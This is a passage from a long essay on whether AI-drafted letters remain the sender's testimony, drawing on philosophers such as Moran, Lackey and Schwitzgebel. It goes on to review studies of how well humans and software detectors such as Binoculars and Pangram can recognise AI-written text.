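People can mean words they did not write, though whether a sender still vouches for an assistant's words is a separate question. The printed verse in a birthday card is not much evidence of the sender's feelings, because the recipient knows that anyone could buy it. Better evidence is the effort of remembering the birthday, going to a shop, choosing a suitable card and posting it in time. The recipient knows roughly how much trouble that is, and she can see whether the card suits her.

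A sender who uses ChatGPT still has to remember the birthday, but a minute of typing can replace most of the other effort. Some people may spend an hour rejecting drafts, as others do when choosing a card, but the recipient can't tell their messages from those that took a minute. Cards can take nearly as little effort, and those that do don't show much affection either. Someone may keep a drawer full of cards and a sheet of stamps at home, and an office may send the same card to every client.

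Another explanation for the difference, from Givi and colleagues, is that the problem is taking credit for someone else's words. Their participants expected to feel as guilty about having a friend secretly write a message as about using AI, but not at all guilty about sending a card with a printed message. The researchers conclude that people who send cards aren't taking credit, because everyone knows they didn't write the verse.

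But honesty can't be the whole explanation, because in the studies by Claessens and colleagues, readers thought less of people who used AI for personal messages even when those people admitted it. Givi and colleagues measured senders' guilt, while Claessens and colleagues measured readers' opinions, so both findings could be right. When someone sends a card, the recipient knows who wrote the verse, and the sender still has to make some effort to choose and send it.

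Readers have long been uneasy about love letters that take no effort. Collins notes in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that a character in George Bernard Shaw's 1898 play *Candida* jokes about a machine that could produce them, then questions whether they would mean anything.

Many people add a few lines of their own beneath a card's printed verse, and recipients tend to read those lines more closely, but an AI assistant can write them too. If Dunne bought a card and copied out an apology that ChatGPT had written, the man would be right to think Dunne had gone to some trouble, but might be wrong to think Dunne had imagined what another six weeks of waiting would be like.

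## Whether assisted text is still the sender's testimony

If Dunne copies out and signs an apology that ChatGPT wrote, he puts his name to all of it without having composed any of it. The same is true of anyone who sends medical advice that an assistant drafted. Since testimony rests on the teller's word, it matters whether people can give their word in sentences they didn't write. Philosophers disagree about whether they can, partly because they disagree about what a speaker gives a hearer.

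### Giving one's word

On the assurance view of testimony, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) argues that the speaker presents a claim as worth believing and accepts the burden of explaining and justifying it if the hearer asks. He contrasts this with Plotinus's picture of souls that have left their bodies and know each other's thoughts directly, so they have no need to talk. If words were useful only as a guide to what the speaker believes, reading minds would be better than talking. But Moran thinks someone who read the speaker's mind would find the same belief and have to work out alone whether it was worth believing.

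*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) compares telling someone something with letting them overhear it. Suppose a woman sees a man who seems to need the time and tells him it is noon. He slights her if he treats her words as no reason at all to believe it, but he could doubt her watch without slighting her. If he had only overheard her telling someone else, ignoring her would not be a slight. Hinchman concludes that to tell someone something is to invite their trust. A person who accepts the invitation may later ask for a reason, and a speaker who can't give one has let them down.

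It is less clear why an assurance should make a claim more likely to be true. Graham, reviewing Moran's 2018 book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, works out an answer on Moran's behalf. The speaker gives the hearer a right to complain if she can't support what she said. She probably wouldn't do that without good grounds, so the hearer can infer that she has them. This is close to the reasoning behind costly signals, since a guarantee is riskier for someone who can't honour it. But it depends on complaints having some effect. If Whitlock's advice is bad, the man with the irregular heartbeat may never find out, and Whitlock may not care what he thinks.

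In *The Presumption of Assurance*, Faulkner (2021) points out that speakers also give assurances they lack the authority to back up. He argues that the hearer's reason to believe comes from trust. Graham doubts that all telling is assuring, because small children tell us where their toys are without taking on the responsibility that comes with giving an assurance.

Moran borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between what a person "gives" and what he "gives off". Dunne gives the man the claim that he should not start the drug yet. Dunne also gives off whatever else his letter reveals, such as his schooling or his mood, perhaps without knowing it. He takes responsibility only for the claim. In Graham's example, a man with a strong Scottish accent says that he is Scottish. A listener who is convinced by the accent is right about the man but isn't believing him.

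Most stylistic cues are like the accent. An assistant could therefore replace nearly everything Dunne gives off without changing his testimony, as long as his claims stayed the same. The man would still have Dunne's word, but less evidence about whether to believe it.

### Letters that a secretary drafted

Employers have long signed letters that they did not write. Suppose the head of a clinic asks her secretary to tell a patient that his test results are normal, then reads the draft and signs it. She has given the patient her word, so if the results turn out to be abnormal, she can't excuse herself by saying that the secretary chose the phrasing. Neither Moran's nor Hinchman's account requires a speaker to compose the sentences, so a sender who checks and endorses an assistant's draft seems to testify in the same way.

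Paterson (2019) gives some support to this comparison by distinguishing the speaker from the person who communicates. She uses cases of people speaking for groups to argue that intending to communicate something is not what makes someone the speaker. For example, a press officer may be the only person who intends to communicate a statement, but the company is the one making it.

The comparison is weaker when an assistant supplies the claims as well as the words. The head of the clinic knew the results and told her secretary what to write. If she had asked the secretary whether the results were normal and signed the secretary's answer, her signature would have been much weaker evidence. People often use assistants in this second way. Whitlock might ask ChatGPT whether a seventy-year-old with an irregular heartbeat should take a blood thinner, and sign the answer.

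Robbins and Blundell (2025), in *Losing Our Voice?*, argue that some messages can't be delegated. They imagine someone whose partner sends his mother to apologise because she is better at it. This wouldn't count as an apology from the partner, and they think an algorithm can't apologise for him either. But in their example the partner says nothing himself. If he had asked his mother what to say and then said it himself, he would have apologised, and Dunne's signed letter is closer to that case.

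Moran's discussion of apologies partly supports Dunne. He says that even when remorse is plain on someone's face, we still want the words, because in saying them the person owns up to it. Dunne does this by signing. But Moran's example assumes the remorse is already obvious, while the man receiving Dunne's apology has only a letter. He gets the acknowledgement without the other evidence of feeling, and the disclosure penalty suggests that recipients want both.

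### What the choice of words shows

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), LessWrong user TsviBT argues that putting one's name to a text is not enough to make it testimony. Two people could publish identical texts after thinking in different ways, and readers would have good reason to respond to them differently. Readers want to ask what a writer considered and rejected, track how often he is right about each subject, and know when two witnesses are both relying on a third. In practice, the texts would also differ, because a writer's words, emphasis and order of argument show how he thinks. Even a badly worded sentence may let a reader work out what he was trying to say.

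Moran could accept some of this. A sender can answer questions about an assistant's draft and stake his reputation on it, and TsviBT would not let him later dismiss it as only AI text. The disagreement is about whether, even then, his own wording would have shown something the draft leaves out.

TsviBT argues against sending even a draft that the sender has checked. If the draft says something surprising that the sender hasn't investigated, he shouldn't send it. If he has investigated it thoroughly, he could write something better himself. If it says nothing surprising, there is no point in sending it. The second step is doubtful for someone like Han, who knows cardiology well but finds English hard to write. The third leaves out the reader, since what is obvious to every cardiologist may be news to a patient.

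TsviBT also grants that the objection weakens as the sender changes more of the draft. Thinking about a text can improve it only if the person thinking would change it if they found a fault. By that test, a sender who searched hard for mistakes and found none has done more than one who skimmed, even if both send the same words.

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, gave a more precise version of the argument about wording in July 2026. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reproduces the main part. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and can't check every detail, so they need what he calls evidence about evidence. Knowing that an expert chose the words gives them some reason to think a text is worth their attention. Experts' word choices reflect distinctions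 that the experts may not be aware of making.

An expert may therefore approve a draft without noticing what it lacks. Schwitzgebel thinks that people easily settle for a roughly right word once it is on the page. They also don't know everything that would have influenced their own choice of word, so they can't check whether the draft reflects it. Suppose Han would have written that the drug "usually" suits men like her correspondent, because she is thinking of the exceptions she has treated. The assistant writes that doctors "generally recommend" it. She sees nothing false in this and sends it. The man is then told what doctors recommend instead of what Han has seen in her own practice.

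This is a problem for the assurance view as well. Moran says the hearer can assume that a belief has "survived the speaker's reflection", but Schwitzgebel doubts that passively agreeing with a draft is enough reflection. The editing experiment by Baumler and colleagues gives him some indirect support, since participants didn't notice how much of their own style was missing from their edited drafts. But the experiment tested style, and nobody seems to have tested whether experts similarly overlook losses of expertise.

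Schwitzgebel also assumes that experts' prose is typically more sensitive to their subject than an AI model's. One commenter on Daily Nous disputed his claim that experts think "differently and better" than the models. Even if Schwitzgebel is right, his argument works best for readers who know the field. Another philosopher may notice a careful "usually", but the man with two letters probably won't.

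Other replies were about how much this evidence adds when readers have better evidence. Dale Miller wrote that human authorship would help him decide whether to read an unpublished paper, but would matter much less once the journal *Ethics* had accepted it. Another philosopher answered that published papers vary widely in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic longer than any reviewer.

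Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. Moran's account suggests why such a proof needs no person to vouch for it. A reader who can follow a proof is convinced by its steps, whatever the person presenting it believes. The man with the irregular heartbeat can't follow the medical evidence, so he has to rely on testimony.

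### Reliable statements

Jennifer Lackey thinks that philosophers have paid too much attention to what speakers believe. In her best-known example, a teacher who rejects evolution teaches it accurately, and her pupils seem to gain knowledge that she doesn't have. Lackey concludes that a speaker's statements matter more than her beliefs for conveying knowledge, according to *Learning from Words*, Philosophy Now's review of her 2008 book. She defends a similar position against Elizabeth Fricker in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015), arguing that the speaker's reliability is what counts. Fricker instead requires the speaker to know what she says.

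This favors assisted text. If an assistant makes Whitlock's statements about blood thinners true more often, his letters become a better source, whether or not he understands them. Critics of the teacher example reply that someone earlier in the chain, such as whoever taught the teacher, did know about evolution. A sender who passes on an assistant's draft may not be able to name any such person.

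The reviewer in Philosophy Now worries that Lackey's view separates being a reliable believer from being a reliable testifier. People were rarely one without the other when they mostly wrote from their own knowledge. With an AI assistant, someone who knows almost nothing about cardiology could send accurate letters about it every week.

But the reader must also be able to tell a reliable source from an unreliable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise between trusting speakers by default and fully requiring positive reasons to trust them. Under this compromise, the hearer needs some evidence, but not much, that the speaker is reliable, and the speaker must actually be reliable. An assistant could make Whitlock's letters more reliable while removing the differences in style the man might have used as evidence.

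### Who answers for the text

Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, is concerned with accountability. Readers have usually been able to identify an author and criticise or even sue them. With AI text, Srivastava argues, responsibility is spread among the person who wrote the prompt, the people who trained the model and those who created the data. Ghostwriters didn't cause this problem, because a ghostwritten text still came from what Srivastava calls "a coherent cognitive source".

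Srivastava's proposals include having a person verify AI text and sign off on it, so that someone can always be held accountable. Much like the clinic head's signature, this settles who has to answer for a mistake but doesn't show how well that person understood what they signed.

The paper is an example. Srivastava acknowledges using AI tools to search the literature, refine the prose and write code. At least two entries in the reference list link to placeholder web addresses instead of the works cited. The paper doesn't show whether an AI tool produced these links, but Srivastava, as sole author, is responsible for them either way. Srivastava's name on the paper doesn't guarantee wide reading, even if a reader takes the long reference list as a sign of it.

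### Corrected, checked and unread letters

The views differ least on grammar correction. If an assistant only adds Han's missing articles, the claims and nearly all the words are still hers. Robbins and Blundell also accept this kind of help, but distinguish it from having ChatGPT write the letter. Han should still reread the result, because Abdulhai and colleagues found that assistants told to correct only grammar sometimes change a claim.

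Suppose Dunne gives an assistant his notes, goes through its draft line by line and looks up the name of the stroke score. On the assurance view, he testifies to everything in the letter. Because Dunne has checked the draft, if the man doubts it, he doubts Dunne's checking as well as the assistant. This differs from doubting a woman's watch, which he could do without doubting her. Lackey would ask whether the checking makes Dunne's statements reliable. For Schwitzgebel, the letter shows that Dunne found nothing to object to, which is weaker evidence of expertise than if he had written it. Robbins and Blundell allow that a person can rework AI output until it counts as their own expression, but the recipient won't know how much was reworked.

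The assurance view is harder to apply if Whitlock sends a draft without reading it. Moran holds that people can give their word only if they are conscious of what they are doing, and that they give it for a particular claim. Whitlock doesn't know what his letter claims. He also isn't sincere in Moran's sense, which means saying what one takes oneself to believe. Yet the man sees a signed letter and is entitled to hold Whitlock to it. Whitlock seems to have taken on a responsibility he is in no position to meet. He could have avoided this by writing "here is what ChatGPT says", which would have passed on the answer without inviting the man to trust him for it.

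*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) quotes Lackey's definition of testimony. Under this definition, a person testifies to something by an act of communication if she reasonably intends it to convey that information, or if others reasonably take it to do so. The unread letter can count as testimony under the second condition, because the man reasonably takes it to convey what it says. Whether he should believe it would then depend largely on how reliable Whitlock's assistant is.

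Invented figures can show what a reader can infer in each case. Suppose again that 30% of the newsletter's correspondents are experts. When they write for themselves, 90% of the experts and 40% of the others avoid a certain mistake about blood thinners. An assistant makes this mistake in 25% of its drafts. Experts who check a draft catch the mistake 70% of the time, and others catch it 10% of the time.

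| What the sender does | Letters without the mistake, from experts and others | All letters without the mistake | Chance that the writer of such a letter is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it and has the grammar corrected | 90% and 40% | 55% | 49% |
| Carefully checks an assistant's draft | 92.5% and 77.5% | 82% | 34% |
| Sends an assistant's draft unread | 75% and 75% | 75% | 30% |

By Lackey's standard, the checked drafts are the best of the three, and even the unread drafts are better than the letters people write themselves. But a reader who can tell that a letter avoids the mistake learns much less about its sender. A sender writing unaided has to get the point right, while one approving a draft only has to leave a correct sentence alone, which is easy even for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

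A better assistant would widen this gap. If it made the mistake in only 4% of its drafts, 97% of the checked letters would be free of it, but the chance that the sender of such a letter was an expert would fall to 31%, barely above the initial chance. So a sender's endorsement of text they didn't write can be good evidence for a claim but weak evidence of what the sender knows.

That may not matter if the man only wants to know whether to start the drug, but it does if he wants to rely on Whitlock for something the letter leaves out, such as what to do if his kidneys get worse. Moran and TsviBT both expect a speaker to be able to answer further questions. In conversation, the man would soon find out whether Whitlock could. By letter he may not, because Whitlock can paste the question into his assistant and sign the reply.

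## Recognising AI prose: readers, detectors and suspicion

Suppose half of the experts and half of the other correspondents used an assistant, and the man with the irregular heartbeat could tell which letters it had written. He could ignore polish in those letters and judge the rest as he did before, so a polished letter written without assistance would again mean a 63% chance of an expert. Polish would then give him 0.12 bits of information on average, compared with 0.07 bits when he can't tell the letters apart and 0.24 bits before assistants. Even perfect recognition would restore less than a third of what he lost, because he still wouldn't see how the assisted writers write on their own.

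Knowing who used an assistant could also be evidence of expertise. If a fifth of experts and four-fifths of the others used one, the man could learn as much about someone's expertise from whether they used an assistant as he once could from their polish. If both groups used assistants equally often, he would learn nothing from it. A detector is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text, so he would still have to find out elsewhere how often experts use assistants.

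### What readers look for

Before ChatGPT was released, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) tested whether 4,600 people could tell if self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-rental sites were written by real users or language models. In the three main experiments of *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, participants identified the source correctly 50–52% of the time. Paying them for accuracy or giving them immediate feedback did not help.

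Participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would explain, so they must have shared some rules of thumb, most of which were wrong.

| Feature of the text | What readers took it for | Where it was more common |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors | AI | Human texts |
| Long words and rare word pairs | AI | Human texts |
| "I" and mentions of family | Human | No clear difference |
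| Nonsense and repetition | AI | AI texts |

Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group mark which texts were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. A simple rule based on those marks identified the source correctly 58.8% of the time, so the participants would have been more accurate if they had ignored most of the cues they noticed. The researchers also used the participants' mistakes to select AI texts that would seem human. Readers judged 65.7% of these to be human writing, compared with 51.7% of the texts that people had written.

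People who often use AI for writing can recognise AI prose far better than those who seldom do. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine freelancers read magazine and newspaper articles, half written by people and half by AI. The four who seldom used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI. Their verdict of "AI" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used AI for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, a likelihood ratio of more than 20. The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

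The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, while the experienced ones knew which words AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The experienced readers also noticed that people will repeat "says", where AI prefers "notes" or "explains".

A single experienced reader is much less reliable than five. One reader flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch as AI. Another caught only 5 of 30 articles by a newer model, and none of the 30 that the model had written to sound more human. The AI articles were all generated from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show whether these readers would have noticed an assistant's changes to Dunne's own draft.

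More recent results for ordinary readers are still poor. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not distinguish news text written by any of six AI models from news text written by humans. (The paper's counts are inconsistent, because it reports 2,318 judgements but also at least five texts per participant, which would make more than 5,000.) Professional experience with student writing doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

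The man's chances therefore depend on how much he himself uses AI for writing. He would also have to think to check, and people rarely suspect AI in everyday messages unless somebody raises the possibility.

### How a detector scores a text

Language models tend to choose likely words, so their prose is easy for other language models to predict. Many detectors use this. A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it. After "Please do not hesitate to", a model might give "reach" a probability of one half, for a surprise of 0.69, and "holler" a probability of one in a thousand, for a surprise of 6.9. A text's log-perplexity is the average surprise of its words.

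Low perplexity is a poor test of AI authorship by itself, because perplexity also depends on the subject of a text. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. A reader wouldn't expect those words together without seeing the request, so the text had high perplexity and looked human by that measure.

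Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second model. At each point in the text, it takes the words that one model predicts next and works out how surprising they would be by the other model's probabilities. The average of these, the log cross-perplexity, estimates how surprising a machine's own choices would be in such an odd text. The score is

*B* = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity.

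The detector Binoculars classifies any text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written, while human texts average about 1. The words in the capybara text had an average surprise (log-perplexity) of 2.20, compared with about 3.0 expected for machine-chosen words. This gave the text a score of 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flagged it.

The detector Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000. It measures how easily a language model could have produced a text, so it can also flag human writing. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well inside the machine range, because models have largely memorised it. At its more sensitive setting, Binoculars caught all 30 of the plain GPT-4o articles that Russell and colleagues tested, but only 22 of 30 articles by a newer model.

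Commercial detectors such as Pangram are mostly classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI texts. According to the organisers of one section of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), Pangram cuts a document into windows of 250–350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI text and flags those above 0.75. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper with some AI text in every window can score 100% even if a person wrote much of it.

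Most people would probably read "98% AI-generated" as a 98% chance that AI wrote the text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, points out that the figure might equally be the share of sentences that look like AI, or a raw score converted to a percentage.

### Error rates on wholly human and wholly AI texts

Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on human and AI writing in June 2026. The human passages, about 500 words each, came from 99 well-known writers and dated from before 2022. Three leading AI models wrote the other passages, either from a plain request or in imitation of one of those writers.

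| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged as AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI passages missed, plain request | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

General-purpose AI models can now detect AI-written text too. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, compared detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and a newer version of Pangram each caught 97% of the wholly AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but Epoch AI's results support the same conclusion.

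These very good results make the early reputation of detectors out of date, but they don't apply to every tool. Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5% without losing accuracy, while a free detector flagged up to 78% of the human texts. Good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared an older version of Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles and found 118 disagreements. In 108 of them, Pangram labelled the article AI and GPTZero labelled it human.

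According to Chicago Booth, the commercial detectors in Jabarian and Imas's study were also less accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words. Dunne's original note has 55 words.

### Mixed texts

Many people who use an assistant also write some of the text themselves, and a label of "human" or "AI" is hardest to interpret for these mixed texts. When people had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, the leading models that Desai and colleagues tested recognised the AI prose only 77–81% of the time. The rate was this low partly because the researchers counted any text that had passed through a model as AI prose. That included one set of documents in which the AI typically changed 2% of the words, and few readers would object to a detector that missed those.

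The NeurIPS organisers had to tell AI copy-editing, which their rules allowed, from AI writing, which they forbade, in about 970 papers. They tested Pangram on extracts from ten papers published in 2022. It flagged the clearly forbidden uses of AI, but none of the uses they considered permissible and none of the extracts in which AI had written a fifth of the text or less. Ten short extracts are not many to base a policy on, although Pangram also gave low scores to all 159 papers from a 2022 conference.

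The share of submissions scoring 100% fell from 28% with the usual windows to 2% with windows of about 100 words. With smaller windows, the detector is less likely to count a person's paragraph as AI because of the one beside it, but it also misses more AI text. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT scored 91% on average with the smaller windows, compared with 100% with the usual ones. The organisers used the smaller windows, rejected 178 papers and, for 123 others, asked the writers for evidence of how they had worked.

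Individual sentences are even harder to classify. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram put identical sentences in different categories when the text around them changed. Its trials were too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the man shouldn't rely on a detector to identify which lines of a letter Dunne wrote.

A reader who treats GPTZero's "mixed" label as grounds for an accusation will also accuse more innocent people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence verdicts.

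### Second-language and autistic writers

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which Schnell describes. Seven detectors judged 91 essays that people had written for a test of English as a foreign language, and on average flagged 61.3% of them as AI. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%. The detectors probably flagged so many of the original essays because learners use common words in familiar patterns, which gives their writing low perplexity.

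Those detectors are now old, and later results vary. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays by learners of English, whether or not someone had corrected the grammar. Schnell also cites a 2024 study of graduate admission essays, in which detectors built for that test showed no bias against second-language writers.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts by second-language writers, all written before ChatGPT's release or in its first weeks. False alarm rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a method based on how highly a model ranks each word. The study has no comparison group of native writers, but it also tested a professionally edited version of every manuscript, and the worst detectors flagged nearly all of those too. Their false alarms seem to come from a problem with academic prose in general or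 from a badly chosen threshold. Among the other detectors, editing lowered one's false alarm rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%.

One of the 13, a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, flagged 93% of the manuscripts. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested what appears to be the same detector on Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from other forums. An error rate from one kind of writing is evidently a poor guide to another. The difference between the two groups of forums is small, and Chambers and Kelley couldn't confirm who was autistic or rule out that some posts really were AI-written.

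None of these studies tests a current commercial detector on a letter like Han's. Epoch AI's study used work by established writers, so its lack of false alarms is only mildly reassuring for her.

### What a flag means

Even a detector with a low error rate can produce many false accusations if few of the texts it checks are AI-written. For example, a newsletter might run 1,000 letters through a detector that flags 90% of AI-written letters and 1% of the others.

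| | A fifth of letters are AI-written | One in fifty is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written letters flagged | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Other letters flagged | 8 of 800 | About 10 of 980 |
| Chance that a flagged letter is AI-written | 96% | 65% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. The second column has so many more human letters that the 1% wrongly flagged come to more than half the number of AI letters caught.

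The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the detection rate when AI text is rare, and measuring it takes a large test. A detector that raises no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a flag in the second column would be right only 75% of the time. Finding no false alarms in 9,687 texts suggests a rate below about 0.03%, which would make the same flag right at least 98% of the time.

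Average figures can also hide a group of writers for whom a flag is much less reliable. If the false-alarm rate were 10% for second-language writers, and a fifth of their letters were AI-written, a flag on one of those letters would be right 69% of the time, but an editor who had read only the average figures would expect 96%.

### Is there a limit to detection?

In 2023, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) argued that detection must become harder as AI prose comes to resemble human prose. Schnell sets out the mathematics for the case where human and AI texts are equally common. The lowest average error that any detector can achieve is

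½ × (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. TV is 0 if AI and people write in exactly the same way, and 1 if no text could have come from both.

Suppose the only clue is whether a letter opens by thanking the reader, and that assistants do this 90% of the time and people 40% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.5, so the lowest possible error rate is 25%. A detector that flags every letter with thanks reaches this rate, wrongly flagging 40% of people's letters and missing 10% of assistants'. If people came to thank their readers as often as assistants do, TV would fall to 0 and the detector could do no better than chance.

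*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues in response that a detector can look at more than one sample. As long as human and AI text still differ, the total variation distance (TV) for a set of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the set grows. In the example, ten letters from the same source would reduce the lowest possible error rate from 25% to about 3%.

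This reply works well for a social media account with hundreds of posts, if the only question is whether the account is a bot. It helps the man less, because he has one letter from each correspondent. A longer letter would give a detector more evidence, but the letter's sentences aren't independent, and Dunne may have written some of them and an assistant the rest.

The limit also doesn't show how close AI prose is to human prose today. The first paper found that the distance was shrinking as models improved, but the 2026 tests show that detectors still catch almost all plain AI text. Assistants' default style must therefore still be quite distinctive, probably because their later training gives them habits that people don't share. Epoch AI's results show that detectors miss more AI text when somebody asks for a different style, and rewriting or paraphrasing can have a similar effect.

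### Origin is not competence or honesty

Suppose a detector correctly flags Whitlock's letter as AI prose. Whitlock may be a cardiologist who dictated his reasoning and checked every line, or he may have asked a chatbot and signed its answer. If the detector doesn't flag Dunne's letter, Dunne may be an experienced nurse or a crank who types his own letters. The flag is a reason for the man reading the letters to stop treating Whitlock's vocabulary as evidence, but it doesn't settle whether he should believe Whitlock about the drug.

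Schnell distinguishes four claims that people often confuse: that a text resembles AI prose, that AI produced it, that a particular person used AI, and that this person broke a rule. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the previous one. For Schnell's own paper, GPT-5.6 Pro suggested early structures and wrote parts of the first drafts. Schnell then corrected the mathematics and rewrote most sections. Labelling the paper "human" or "AI" would leave out most of this process.

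A detector that could tell whose ideas a text contains would be more useful to the man. Desai and colleagues asked their models to judge the source of the ideas separately from the source of the prose. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was right 97% of the time. When a person had written up an AI's ideas, the other leading models were much less reliable, and were right only 30% to 80% of the time. Even if a detector correctly showed that Whitlock had thought of his advice himself, the advice could still be bad.

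The models could sometimes identify the writer as well. Given only the text, Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 conference. This might help a reader check whether a letter signed by a famous cardiologist was in her usual style. But it works only for people with a lot of writing online. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, could not name the author of any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. It probably could not identify Dunne either.

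### "ai;dr"

Some readers stop reading when they suspect a text is AI-written, without trying to confirm it. *AI;DR* (Furze, 2026) traces the abbreviation "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read") to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on in February 2026, after someone used it about a long resignation letter by a safety researcher at Anthropic. Two days later, a developer used the abbreviation as the title of a blog post, asking why anyone should read something its author "couldn't be bothered to write".

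As Furze explains, "ai;dr" is a judgement about where a text came from, whereas the older "tl;dr" is a complaint that a text is too long. Readers make this judgement from signs such as the word "delve", dashes and tidy lists of three. Such signs can be evidence about a large body of writing. Furze cites a study of 15 million biomedical abstracts that used unusual rises in the frequency of certain words to estimate that AI had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024. The same researchers warn against treating these words as proof that an individual author used AI.

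Readers with too much to read can reasonably skip texts that seem to have taken no effort, but careful use of AI can look the same on the page as careless use. Furze compares this with an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song. The tappers expected half of their listeners to recognise it, but listeners got only 3 of 120 right, because the tune was only in the tapper's head. Similarly, a writer may remember rejecting forty of an assistant's suggestions, but the reader sees only the ones the writer kept.

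Readers' accusations may also be wrong. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studied Amazon reviewers who suspected that AI had written a book. Some may have been experienced users who recognised the style, and others may have been guessing. The study does not show which was more common.

### Avoiding the style

Writers who know about these signs try to avoid them. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, has always liked dashes. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, he complains that each time he uses one, he now has to wonder whether readers will think AI wrote the piece. "Delve" has become less common since people began to mock it, according to research cited in Mezeklieva's *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (2026). Words that attract less attention, such as "significant", have continued to spread.

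In an experiment by Mezeklieva, each participant edited a news article to make it seem less like AI writing, then passed it to the next. They were competing with a simulated AI that had supposedly learned the previous participants' tricks. Participants kept finding changes that they thought worked, but the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied. Grammatical and spelling errors increased only slightly, and only in the early rounds. Nobody else judged whether the edited articles seemed more human, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes helped.

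*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested whether warning writers about AI detection affects how human their texts seem to readers. All 21 writers used a chatbot, and Tabach warned roughly half of them that a detector would check their work. Readers who compared pairs of texts picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. Tabach treats this as clearly better than chance because there were 1,999 comparisons, but they all involved the same 21 writers, so two or three unusual texts could have produced the result.

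If enough writers avoid a word, its absence stops being a sign of human writing, and a developer can train the next assistant to avoid it too. People who have never heard that dashes look suspicious will keep using them. Han, who learned from textbooks that recommended a formal style, may well be one of them.

Stanford Humanities Center's *When Clarity Starts to Sound Like AI, Democracy Is in Trouble* argues that clear writing has become suspect. Its author ran a piece of their own writing through GPTZero, which labelled it AI-generated and gave "Robotic Formality" as one reason. The service offered to "humanize" the text, and the new version passed as 100% human but was chattier and less precise. This one false alarm is little evidence about GPTZero, which made none on Epoch AI's 495 passages. But the author has seen the same reaction in class, where students pause and glance at each other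 when something careful and composed comes up.

The essay's main concern is communication between strangers. Plain prose let people with no shared background consider each other's reasons, even if the writer didn't have an appealing personality. If writers must now prove they are human through wit or a distinctive voice, they will mostly convince readers who already share their taste. Han could add a joke to her letter, but the man might find it odd or rude from a doctor he doesn't know. Plain English was never equally easy for everyone, as is partly acknowledged in the essay, but strangers could at least learn it.

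### Gullibility or injustice

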